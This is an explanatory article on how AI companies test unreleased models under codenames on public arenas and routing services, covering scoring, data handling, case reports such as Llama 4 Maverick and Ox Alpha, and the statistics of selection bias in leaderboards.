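# Anonymous pre-release testing of AI models on public chatbot arenas

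## How an unreleased model is tested under a codename

In anonymous pre-release testing, an AI company puts an unreleased model on a public comparison website under a codename. Visitors chat with the model and judge its answers without knowing who made it, and the company learns how well people like the model before committing to a release. The largest such website is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has used its present name since 28 January 2026. Visitors to Arena read two answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one, and the site uses the votes to rank models on a public leaderboard.

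By the time a new model appears on the leaderboard, its provider may have tested several versions on the arena's users and discarded all but one, and the leaderboard doesn't show the discarded versions. The score of a version chosen from many may therefore be too high. Thousands of people may also have used the model, usually before its provider has publicly described its risks, and it is unclear what their use reveals about those risks.

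### One model's passage through the test

Suppose a provider has three candidate versions, or variants, of its next chatbot and wants to know which one people prefer. It opens an endpoint for each variant, which is a network address where Arena can send a prompt and get an answer back. The model runs on servers that the provider controls, so Arena has to trust the provider about much of what happens behind that address. LMArena's 2024 *Chatbot Arena Policy* required a listed model's endpoint to be version-controlled and to stay the same while the model was listed.

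The later steps follow Arena's policy, last updated on 30 April 2026. Arena gives each unreleased model its own anonymous label. A model counts as unreleased if its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are not open and it is not available through any public service or programming interface. Any provider may test several variants before a release, as Arena's capacity allows.

The public tests the variants in battles, where a visitor types a prompt and Arena shows answers from two models side by side. The visitor cannot choose the models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena's earlier votes, describes four buttons under the answers: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. An undecided visitor can ask the same two models follow-up questions before voting. After the vote, Arena shows the models' names, or the codename if a model is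 unreleased. The site then draws a new pair for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Votes that people cast once they know the names do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

Every Arena battle includes at least one publicly available model, and at least a fifth of battles include only public models. Unreleased models can therefore appear in up to four out of five battles, but they are never paired with each other. The provider's three variants can be compared only through their results against public models. Arena also shows new models more often than others, as LMArena told users in a 2025 post reintroducing the platform, so that new models collect votes quickly.

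Testing continues until the variant's rating stabilizes, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more, or until the provider withdraws the variant. Providers can't withdraw a public model once its test has begun, and Arena completes the test and publishes the score. For unreleased variants, Arena shares the results privately with the provider and removes the models from the site. The provider then releases one variant or none, and the scores of the discarded variants stay private. If the provider releases one, Arena marks any score from the anonymous period as preliminary until enough new votes have come in, and its rules set further conditions for a listing.

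### From votes to a score

Votes record wins and losses between pairs, whereas a ranking needs one number for each model. Arena computes that number with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assigns every competitor a strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Arena reports the strengths on a logarithmic scale that resembles chess ratings. If A has the score a and B has the score b, then

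P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Two models with equal scores each have an even chance of winning a battle. A lead of 50 points corresponds to winning about 57% of battles, 100 points to about 64%, 200 points to about 76% and 400 points to about 91%. Even when a gap looks large on a leaderboard, voters may have preferred the lower-ranked model in more than a third of battles.

In a technical post on an extended version of the model, Arena writes the win probability with the sigmoid function and gets its scores by multiplying the fitted coefficients by 400 and adding 1,000. The percentages above follow only if those coefficients express the odds in powers of ten. If the formula is read literally, with the natural sigmoid, a gap of 100 points would mean a win rate of 56%.

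The platform originally used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after every game. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post by LMSYS, the research organisation then running the site, announced the change to Bradley–Terry. Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits players whose form rises and falls, but it means that the same votes processed in a different order produce different ratings. A fixed version of a language model does not change, so it makes more sense to take all the votes together and find the scores that make the recorded results most probable. Bradley–Terry does this, in practice through logistic regression.

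A test of the minimum length gives a provider only a rough estimate of a variant's strength. In a simplified case with no ties, a variant that wins 570 of 1,000 battles against opponents all rated 1,400 would score about 1,449. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly 22 points either side of that score, so a second variant of the same true strength could easily score 15 points higher or lower by chance. LMArena publishes such intervals with its scores, along with the range of ranks each model might hold.

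The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every model's score would not change any prediction. This limits what the scores can show about safety. If one set of models all gave reckless medical advice and another set all gave careful advice, the two sets would have the same scores if voters' preferences within each set were the same. Visitors can press "both are bad", but a Bradley–Terry score doesn't measure how bad either answer was.

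### What the user, the platform and the provider see

The user sees two answers and, after voting, the names of the two models. If one name is a codename, the user does not learn which company made the model, what the company wants to find out, or how many other variants of it are being tested. Arena does disclose the general arrangement. Its FAQ describes the codenamed models as pre-release versions, and its *How It Works* tells visitors that the site collects their prompts and shares some of their feedback with developers.

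The platform has more information than anyone else involved in the test, since it knows who is behind each codename and holds the prompt, both answers and the vote. Under Arena's *Privacy Policy*, it may also log a visitor's IP address, device and general location, and whether the visitor highlighted or copied a model's answer.

A provider gets information from its own endpoint and from Arena. Every prompt the codenamed model answers has to reach the servers that run it, so the provider can collect prompts from the first battle, long before the model has a score. Users consent to this under Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement*, which adds that the outside AI services may not be obliged to keep the content confidential. The rival's answer and the vote do not need to reach those servers. Any information about them comes from what Arena passes on, which is the private results and conversation data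 meant to help the provider improve its models. The number of prompts a provider receives depends on how many models it has in battles and how often they appear. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the platform, found that providers' shares were very unequal.

Arena's documents differ on how much identifying information it shares with this data. According to the FAQ, Arena de-identifies anything it shares with a provider, and its testing policy mentions automated tools that remove personal and sensitive data. Under the Privacy Policy, however, Arena may disclose user content "and other personal information" to model developers, who may use it to evaluate and improve their products. Perhaps the de-identification promise covers the datasets that Arena prepares afterwards, while the Privacy Policy also covers live traffic. Visitors cannot tell which applies to a given prompt, so Arena's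 advice to leave out sensitive information seems sound.

### Stealth models

Other companies run similar arenas. The data-labelling firm Scale AI opened one in September 2025 that ranks models by the votes of unpaid contributors in more than 100 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Companies can also reach early users through services such as OpenRouter, which give software developers access to many companies' models through one interface. A model that appears there without its maker's name is called a stealth model. Developers choose the model deliberately, use it for their own work, sometimes for hours, and see no second answer beside its own.

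An arena provides a controlled comparison because two randomly paired models answer the same prompt, but users usually interact with them only briefly and cast a single vote. A stealth listing provides evidence from longer use and more realistic tasks, often with the model built into a developer's own program. It has no built-in comparison, so the provider must judge the model's performance from logs, complaints and traffic volume.

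### Canary releases, A/B tests and shadow deployments

An arena test can be compared with three established ways that software companies try out new versions on live traffic. In a canary release, engineers send a small share of real traffic to the new version and increase the share in steps if no problems appear. In an A/B test, they randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare a result that they chose beforehand. In a shadow deployment, they copy live requests to the new version and record how it handles them, while users continue to receive the old version's output.

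| Practice | Who is exposed to the new version | Who monitors, and for what | Whether users know | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary release | A small share of the product's real users | The operator's engineers and automatic alarms, for errors, crashes and delays | Usually not | The operator sends traffic back to the old version |
| A/B test | A random group of the product's users | The operator's analysts, for a chosen measure such as purchases or return visits | Usually not | The operator ends the experiment |
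| Shadow deployment | Nobody sees its output | The operator's engineers, for differences from the old version | Usually not | The operator stops copying requests |
| Arena pre-release test | Visitors who come to compare models | Voters, for the better answer; the provider can study its logs; Arena may review content | They know that they are comparing unnamed models, but not whose | The provider withdraws the model, or Arena removes it |

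The arena test most resembles an A/B test, because both choose at random what each person sees. It is more precise in one respect, since each person judges both versions on the same prompt and differences between people largely cancel out. But an A/B test can track what users do over days or weeks, whereas the arena records which response someone preferred just after reading them. Advice that sounds convincing but later turns out to be wrong can therefore win an arena vote, while an A/B test that tracked complaints or returning users might catch the problem.

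Arena testing is better than a canary release on consent but worse on monitoring. Visitors to Arena have chosen to try unfamiliar models, while users of a product under a canary release generally have not. However, a canary release works because someone decides in advance which signals count as failure, and the rollout stops when those signals appear. A lost battle on Arena is not a comparable signal, because the voter gives no reason and the losing answer may have been dangerous or merely dull. Under its terms, Arena may monitor and screen content but has no obligation to, and it disclaims responsibility for what it calls the "raw output" of other companies' services. A provider can run its own alarms on its endpoint, but Arena's published procedure does not require this.

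The terms also restrict who may use the site and how. Visitors must be at least 18 years old or of legal age to form a contract. They may not query the site by automated means or try to obtain output that is unlawful, promotes violence or self-harm, or contains malicious code. These rules are sensible for a public website, and some visitors no doubt ignore them, but they prohibit much of what safety testers do, which is to request such output systematically and in large numbers.

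Removing a model is easy in all of these practices, but it only stops further exposure. It cannot undo what someone has already done based on an answer, or retrieve a prompt the provider has already received. Shadow deployment avoids the first problem, provided that the new version cannot take actions of its own, because users never see its answers. It is the only one of these methods that an arena cannot imitate, since people must read the answers to vote on them.

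### From a Berkeley project to a company

Students and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, reported over 240,000 votes after several months and found that the crowd's judgements agreed well with those of expert raters. The tests for providers started in March 2024, when the project lived on grants and donations. Some of this money came from interested parties. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, citing Bloomberg in *Yapay zekâ testlerinin kalbi şirketleşiyor*, named Google's data-science platform Kaggle, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI company Together AI.

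The founders set up Arena Intelligence Inc. in April 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025) reported. Arena said at the time that they had not fully worked out a business model but knew that AI companies wanted neutral and reliable evaluation. A month later the company raised $100 million from a group led by Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office. PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025) put the valuation at $600 million, citing a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources.

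LMArena launched a paid service called AI Evaluations in September 2025. It offers model developers and other firms detailed evaluations based on LMArena users' feedback, samples of the underlying data, and guaranteed delivery times. In a press release of 6 January 2026, LMArena named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with, and put its annualised revenue for December at more than $30 million. By June the figure had reached $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026). An annualised figure projects a short period over a whole year, and the company's income depends on how much testing its customers buy, so the figure could fall if developers release fewer models.

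The company's valuation rose along with its revenue, from $1.7 billion after a $150 million round in January 2026 to $3.1 billion after a $200 million round in October. UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation* based its account of the October round on a TechCrunch report. Audience figures are less consistent. The January press release gave more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month. Sacra, a private-company research firm, counted 10 million monthly visitors in June, and 700 million conversations and 82 million votes since launch. By October the company was claiming tens of millions of visitors a month. The published figures don't include how many of these people encountered an unreleased model. LMArena did add the aside "so many codenames!" when it mentioned more than 400 new model evaluations between May 2025 and January 2026.

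Arena earns its money from the companies whose models it ranks, and it earns more when they test more. It has promised to evaluate all models by the same method, whether or not a company pays for testing, and to keep the leaderboard free. Outsiders can partly check this by recomputing rankings, because Arena has published its leaderboard code and releases a fraction of its votes. But the results of private tests go only to the customer, so nobody outside the two companies can see how many variants the customer tested to get a score or how the rejected ones performed.

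## Case reports: codenamed models from 2024 to 2026

Most pre-release tests leave no public trace. A few became known because users noticed an impressive model without a maker and a company later claimed it. Meta's became known because outsiders noticed that the model with the high score was not the one Meta had released. Eight cases have drawn particular attention:

| Name during the test | Where it ran | First noticed | What it turned out to be |
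|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2-chatbot | Arena | April 2024 | A model linked to OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental | Arena | April 2025 | A chat-tuned version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick |
| summit | Arena | Summer 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| nano-banana | Arena | August 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
| Pony Alpha | OpenRouter | February 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5 |
| Hunter Alpha | OpenRouter | March 2026 | Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro |
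| HappyHorse | Artificial Analysis's Video Arena | April 2026 | A video model from Alibaba |
| Ox Alpha | OpenRouter and OpenCode | August 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash |

### gpt2-chatbot

In late April 2024, Arena users noticed a model labelled gpt2-chatbot. The label suggested GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, but the answers were close in quality to those of the best models of the day. Users suspected that OpenAI had made it, partly because the model named OpenAI as its maker when asked. That is weak evidence, since many models were trained on text from ChatGPT and give the same answer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, encouraged the speculation by posting that he had a soft spot for gpt2.

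On 30 April LMSYS said it worked with providers to offer unreleased models for anonymous "preview testing". The software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted a passage from the statement on his blog, and that passage names no model. Two more models with similar codenames appeared in May. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May, William Fedus, a researcher at the company, said it had been testing a version of GPT-4o under the name im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot. He did not say how that version differed from the one OpenAI released, and his remark did not cover the original gpt2-chatbot.

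### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released two Llama 4 models over a weekend in April 2025, the smaller Scout and the mid-sized Maverick, and let anyone download the weights. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Maverick immediately took second place on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Meta highlighted the result in its press release. A commenter on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, quoted the sentence in which Meta attributed the score of 1,417 to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick.

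Researchers discovered that Meta had given Arena a variant "optimized for conversationality" rather than the Maverick that people could download, according to Slashdot's *Meta Got Caught Gaming AI Benchmarks*. The variant appeared on the leaderboard under Meta's own product name, so it was not strictly a codenamed model. But Meta had also been testing variants privately, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* later counted 27 of them before the launch.

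heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Arena had not specifically prohibited customised versions. Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name, but had not stated that the result did not apply to the freely available model. Asked about this, Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. Its vice-president for generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, also denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. A careful reader of the announcement could have worked out that two versions existed, but not how differently they would perform.

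In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. Arena announced that it would revise its policies. It also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and added the downloadable Maverick to the site as a separate entry, which let outsiders judge the matter.

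By 12 April the downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Older models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked above it. The fall of thirty places may exaggerate the difference in quality, since The Decoder noted that the score differences between models were often marginal. When many models have nearly equal scores, a modest drop in points can lower a model's rank by many places.

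Even so, the two results come close to a controlled comparison. Visitors to the same site judged both versions within a short period, so changes in the audience or the competition can hardly explain a gap this large. The comparison alone can't establish why the experimental version scored higher. Tuning for conversation probably made it more appealing to voters. Meta may also have chosen it because it scored highest among many candidates, in which case some of its lead was luck. The commenter on thezvi suspected both causes.

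The published battles contain the prompts, both answers and the votes. A Beebom writer who read through them was baffled that users consistently preferred answers that were wordy and often wrong (*Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*). This is one reader's impression, without a count of the errors or a second judge, and Arena selected the battles, so they may not be typical. If the impression is right, the version that did so well with voters was also a less reliable source of facts.

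The mismatch also limits what an arena test can contribute to safety. Even if thousands of conversations with the experimental Maverick had turned up no dangerous advice, they would not have tested the version that people downloaded. Tuning for a chattier style could make a model more or less likely to refuse a request or agree with a mistaken user.

Arena could expose the difference between the tested model and the released one only because Meta had published the released model's weights, which gave Arena a second version to run. When a company keeps its weights private, outsiders can compare the two versions only through services the company operates.

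### summit and nano-banana

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on Arena under the codename summit before releasing it on 7 August 2025. Because OpenAI did not publish the weights, the evidence that summit was GPT-5 comes from disclosures by the companies involved. The released model may also have differed from the one voters tested, for example by having different hidden instructions or a different limit on how long it reasons before answering.

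Google's test of nano-banana, a model that generates and edits images, overlapped with that release. Users admired its edits and soon suspected Google, partly because Google employees had been posting bananas on social media. Google released the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on 26 August, and the nickname proved so popular that the company kept using it. By then the codename concealed little, so a voter who had seen those posts and recognised the model's style could have favoured its image because Google made it, a kind of bias that an anonymous test should remove.

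### Pony Alpha and the use of token counts

In 2026 the best-known anonymous tests were stealth listings on OpenRouter. OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia had used the service this way before, according to GeekPark's Chinese-language overview, *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026). It cites OpenRouter co-founder Alex Atallah, who said after one of these tests that the platform and the model's makers wanted to see how people would use and judge a model without knowing who made it.

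Pony Alpha appeared on 6 February 2026, free to use, and processed more than 40 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) on its first day, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. Users guessed that it was a new DeepSeek, a new Grok or a version of Claude. Other evidence suggested it came from the Beijing company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. The model called itself GLM in response to some prompts, its style resembled theirs, and Zhipu had already said that GLM-5 would arrive around the Spring Festival.

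Token counts offered firmer evidence. Most model providers have their own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and keep it for a long time. Two tokenizers may divide the same unusual string into different numbers of tokens, and OpenRouter reports how many tokens each request uses. A developer can therefore send odd strings to the unknown model and look for a known tokenizer that produces the same counts. *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026), published two days after the launch, described a script that did this. Because the method identifies only a family of tokenizers, it could rule out companies whose tokenizers gave other counts, but it probably could not have distinguished a hypothetical GLM-4.8 from a GLM-5.

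Zhipu confirmed after five days that Pony Alpha was GLM-5. OpenRouter later described it on its page as an early test version, so the model developers had used may not have been identical to the one Zhipu released.

### Hunter Alpha and a mistaken guess

Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March. In tests by Reuters, reported in an article carried by TechCentral, the model described itself as Chinese and gave May 2025 as its training cutoff, the same date that DeepSeek's chatbot gives. When Reuters asked who had made it, it replied, "I only know my name, my parameter scale and my context window length." The listing advertised about a trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens, both of which matched rumours about DeepSeek's next model.

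Two engineers disagreed about whether Hunter Alpha came from DeepSeek. Daniel Dewhurst thought the model's reasoning pattern was probably the strongest sign that it did, because reasoning style is hard to disguise. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmarks, thought DeepSeek unlikely because Hunter Alpha handled tokens differently and its architecture also seemed different. Ozkul was proved right within about a week of the launch, when, TVN24 reported, Xiaomi's AI team identified Hunter Alpha as an early internal test build of MiMo-V2-Pro. Luo Fuli, a former DeepSeek researcher, led the project. Her background might help explain any resemblance to DeepSeek's models, though nobody has shown that it does.

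Users also disagreed about the model's quality. One user quoted in NDTV's *Mysterious Hunter Alpha AI Goes Viral* said it was about as good as Llama 3, which was then almost two years old. Hunter Alpha still processed over 160 billion tokens within days, many of them through coding tools and agent software, which plans tasks and operates other programs. According to its listing, the provider recorded all prompts and answers and could use them to improve the model.

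### HappyHorse

In April 2026, Alibaba anonymously entered a video model called HappyHorse in the Video Arena run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. For a time it ranked first, ahead of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0. After several days of speculation, Alibaba said that its ATH innovation team had made the model. GeekPark treated the episode mainly as marketing, since a change at the top of a ranking is news by itself, and did not compare the anonymous model with any later release. That month, the financial-technology company Ant tested a language model on OpenRouter as Elephant Alpha and later released it as Ling-2.6-flash.

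### Ox Alpha

Z.ai repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in August. On the 20th it began offering Ox Alpha free on OpenRouter and through OpenCode, a coding agent that runs in a terminal window. OpenCode described the usage limits as near unlimited and advertised a capacity of 100 trillion tokens a day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026). In six days the model processed about 23 trillion tokens, which News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026) called the biggest launch in OpenRouter's history. The total overstates how varied the work was, because a coding agent resends much of the same text at every step. All of the traffic ran on Chinese AI chips, so the week also tested the hardware and software Z.ai used to serve the model.

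Constantin (2026) reported in *A free AI model is winning over developers* that early on, most people suspected Z.ai had made the model, but one analysis of the tokenizer pointed to Microsoft's MAI models. CTGT, a research firm, then measured token counts on eleven probes, including Thai, Korean, Arabic and emoji, and all eleven matched the tokenizer of Z.ai's GLM-5 series. The model allowed a maximum of 1.0 for temperature, which controls how random its output is. That limit fits Z.ai's documented range and rules out Google, OpenAI and xAI. A faulty request also produced the same distinctive error message as Z.ai's own service.

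CTGT published this analysis on 24 August, two days before Z.ai confirmed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash, according to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*. The model had been running with a hidden instruction not to reveal its origin, which could stop it from naming Z.ai but did not affect the token counts or the error message.

Users' findings depended on how much testing they did. In a set of results that circulated online, Ox Alpha solved about eight of ten software-engineering tasks, ahead of several well-known models. A later community test with more tasks put its success rate at about 63%. The two figures are compatible, since eight successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate from about 49% to 94%. On an abstract reasoning test called INDUCTION, the researcher Serafim Batzoglou needed 551 requests to get 87 scorable results, because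 many requests returned nothing or an error. GeekPark reported that he could not tell whether the model or its connection through OpenRouter was at fault.

Z.ai published the weights on the day it confirmed the model's identity, and OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) now equates the tested model with the released one, without calling the tested model an early version. Of the four 2026 cases in the table, this one has the closest documented link between test and release. That link still depends on the company's word unless someone saved enough of Ox Alpha's answers to compare with answers from the published weights.

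It was less clear what happened to users' data. According to OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha*, the unnamed provider kept prompts and answers but did not use them for training, while OpenCode's description emphasised that no data was retained. A developer about to give the model access to a company's code would not have known which company to ask which account was correct.

### After Ox Alpha

Union Alpha, which joined OpenRouter on 16 September, was Pareto, from a company called Unbiased, and Space Bunny Alpha, which followed on 23 September, was MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, according to OpenRouter's *Stealth*. Crouton Alpha, a small model for routine coding and document work, arrived on 3 November. Five days later OpenRouter still had not named its maker, and described the provider only as a third party that had chosen to remain anonymous during the preview.

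### Safety findings from the anonymous periods

Among the accounts cited above, only those of Ox Alpha include a finding that bears on safety. CTGT measured the model's censorship by giving it matched pairs of prompts, one politically sensitive and one neutral. The model answered much as an American model would on Xinjiang and Taiwan, the usual subjects of Western censorship tests. But it was as restricted as DeepSeek V4 Flash, the most censored model CTGT had tested, on Xi Jinping and the legitimacy of the Chinese government. Seven topics accounted for almost all of its censorship score.

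CTGT's method for finding political censorship also applies to dangerous advice, although the two problems are different. CTGT found the censorship by preparing questions on many topics, each with a neutral counterpart. A user who asked only about Taiwan would have concluded that the model was uncensored, and trillions of tokens of ordinary use were no substitute for systematic testing. Even in CTGT's test, the model refused one prompt about the dissident Liu Xiaobo, then answered it in full on a second attempt with the same settings, so a single try could have given either result.

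The accounts of the other seven models mention no safety problem that anyone found and made public during the anonymous period. This is very weak evidence that none occurred. Most are news stories and blog posts about who made a model and how well it performed, written by people who were not looking for hazards. The provider has the fullest record of what a model did, in its logs. According to NDTV, companies test anonymously partly so that they can correct faults without the reputational damage of a flawed launch, and a company with that aim has little reason to publish the faults it finds. Someone who received harmful advice from gpt2-chatbot or Hunter Alpha would also have had no named company to complain to, and might never have learned which product the advice came from.

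That summer, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, a model related to Ox Alpha, because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It is unclear whether the way people used Ox Alpha contributed to the decision.

### How far the cases generalise

These cases show that large companies in the United States and China test unreleased models on the public under other names. With Llama 4, the model people judged also differed from the one they later received. Pony Alpha and Hunter Alpha were described as early versions, which suggests smaller differences between the tested and released models, but nobody has measured them.

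These cases are a poor guide to how common such practices are. A codenamed model becomes famous when people like it, which gives its maker good reason to claim it. If voters find a model dull or unreliable, the provider can withdraw it without comment, so the known cases overrepresent successes. There are also too few cases to calculate a rate, and LMArena's published count of new model evaluations does not separate out unreleased models. Mismatches between the tested and released versions, like Meta's, are even harder to count when a company keeps its weights private.

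## Theory and simulation: how picking the best of many variants raises a score

When a provider tests several variants and publishes the highest score, that score will usually be too high, even if every vote was honest. Part of the winner's lead may reflect a real preference among voters, and part is luck. In 2025 Arena and its critics gave very different estimates of the effect, largely because the critics included both real preference and luck, while Arena counted only luck.

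### Why the highest score is biased

Suppose a provider enters the same model three times under different codenames, and that its true Arena score is 1,400. Each copy is tested with different visitors, prompts and opponents, so each wins a slightly different share of its battles. The measured scores might be 1,393, 1,401 and 1,408. Each score is a fair estimate because it was equally likely to be too high or too low. But the provider publishes whichever score is highest, in this case 1,408.

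A measured score is the sum of two quantities:

measured score = true strength + noise

The noise in a variant's score averages zero if the provider picked that variant in advance, but more than zero if the variant was picked for scoring highest, because good luck helps a variant score highest. The winner's measured score therefore exceeds its true strength on average, and this excess is the selection bias. Statisticians also call it the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

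*The Leaderboard Illusion* includes a short proof that works for noise of any shape. Let F(x) be the probability that one variant's measured score is x or lower. If N variants draw their scores independently from the same distribution, the highest is x or lower only when all N are, and the probability of that is F(x) multiplied by itself N times. Multiplying a fraction by itself makes it smaller, so the highest score is less likely than a single score to fall below any given x. Summing the difference over all values of x gives the gap between the two averages:

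E(highest) − E(single) = ∫ [F(x) − F(x)^N] dx

The gap between the winner's score and an average variant's score is positive whenever there are at least two variants and their scores vary. The scores can vary because of luck or because some variants are better than others, and the proof does not separate these causes. Selection bias is the difference between the winner's score and the winner's own strength, which equals the gap only if the variants are identical.

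### The size of the bias for identical variants

After a few thousand votes, the noise closely follows a normal distribution. For identical variants, the bias is then the standard error (the typical size of the noise) times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. That maximum is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, about 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50, so the first ten variants add more bias than the next forty.

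These figures are a worked example, not a published estimate. Suppose each variant plays 3,000 battles without ties against opponents of equal strength. The standard error of its win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 3,000), or about 0.91 percentage points. Near an even record, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 points on the Arena scale, so the standard error of the score is about 6.3 points. The top score among 50 identical variants will therefore be too high by about 2.25 × 6.3, or 14 points, on average. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of variants, and for 1,000 votes per variant, the minimum under Arena's 2026 policy.

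| Identical variants tested | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Bias after 1,000 votes each | Bias after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table. Ties may explain the difference. If a tie counts as half a win, it moves a score less than a win or a loss does, so luck has less influence. With ties in a third of the battles, the 14 points would fall to just under 12.

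The number of votes matters more than this discrepancy. LMArena's technical note on the simulation, *Feedback on Figure 7*, assumed at least 3,000 battles per model. But according to LMArena's reply, the site had previously announced the scores of pre-release models after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. With 2,000 votes, the best of 50 identical variants would score about 17 points too high.

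An error of 14 points makes two equal models appear to split their battles 52 to 48. That is a small difference in win rate, but it can move a model several places where scores are close together. When Cohere, the company behind much of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, entered the same model twice, the copies finished 17 points apart with four other models between them. A provider could exploit this deliberately by entering exact copies of a model, though any gain would be due to luck. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes earlier research on "strategic candidacy", which found that providers can benefit from submitting copies of a model.

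### What fresh votes correct

The luck that put a variant first does not carry over to later votes. Suppose the provider chooses the best of 50 identical variants on 3,000 votes each, and the winner then collects 2,000 fresh votes. If Arena pools all 5,000, the original votes are still biased and make up three-fifths of the total, so the score is still between 8 and 9 points too high. If Arena uses only the fresh votes, the bias disappears, because those votes played no part in the choice. But a score from 2,000 votes is less precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15 points either side.

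Pooling removes the bias slowly. It takes 3,000 fresh votes to halve it, 10,000 to reduce it to about 3 points, and roughly 40,000 to get it below 1 point. LMArena wrote that selection bias "quickly goes to zero" because new users keep voting. The bias does approach zero, but the speed depends on how often the model appears in battles and whether Arena keeps the early votes in the score.

In the same reply, LMArena promised to label a model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 votes after its release, but only if its provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. A provider that tested exactly ten would have avoided the label, although the best of ten identical variants has about two-thirds of the bias of the best of fifty. Arena's 2026 policy closes this gap by treating any score from the anonymous period as preliminary. But if Arena pools votes from before and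 after release and removes the label after 2,000 new ones, more than half of the original bias remains.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, used the same idea to measure the bias on fixed benchmarks, where every model answers the same tasks. They split each benchmark's tasks in half, ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. Averaged across benchmarks, the error in the top model's score was 2.38 percentage points. That figure overstates the bias of a full benchmark, because halving the number of tasks adds noise, but it confirms that the leader's score tends to fall on tasks that weren't used to rank it.

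### When the variants really differ

Providers rarely test 50 copies of one model. Their variants usually differ in training or instructions, and voters may really prefer some of them. Suppose the true strengths of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and Arena measures each with 3,000 votes. The spread of the measured scores combines the real differences with the noise:

√(20² + 6.3²) ≈ 21 points

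The highest of the 27 measured scores will be about 42 points (2.00 × 21) above the family's average. Real differences between variants account for 400 of the 440 units of variance, or 91%, and if the distributions are normal, they account for the same percentage of the winner's lead. The winner is therefore about 38 points stronger than an average variant, and luck adds about 4 points to its score.

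The split depends on how much the variants differ:

| Standard deviation of true strengths | Real gain from choosing the best of 27 | Bias from luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 points | 13 points |
| 5 points | 6 points | 10 points |
| 10 points | 17 points | 7 points |
| 20 points | 38 points | 4 points |
| 40 points | 79 points | 2 points |

Luck adds the most to the winner's score when the variants are nearly equal in quality. As they differ more, the winner's lead grows and luck inflates its score less, because a clearly better variant can come first without luck. If each of the 27 variants that Meta tested before Llama 4 had collected 3,000 votes, luck would have added at most about 13 points to the winner's score on average.

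Fresh votes remove only the part of the winner's lead that came from luck. In the example with a spread of 20 points, the winner's score would fall by about 4 points in a new test, but its real lead of 38 points would remain, since new visitors would prefer it for the same reasons. "Real" means only that voters prefer the variant, which may or may not make it the better model.

The 38-point gain is also measured against an average variant, which a provider without access to an arena would not necessarily release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* explains that developers typically finish with several candidates that are good at different tasks and have to choose one. A clear lead on an arena can decide which one they release. If internal tests would have picked the same variant, testing on the arena did not make the released model any more capable.

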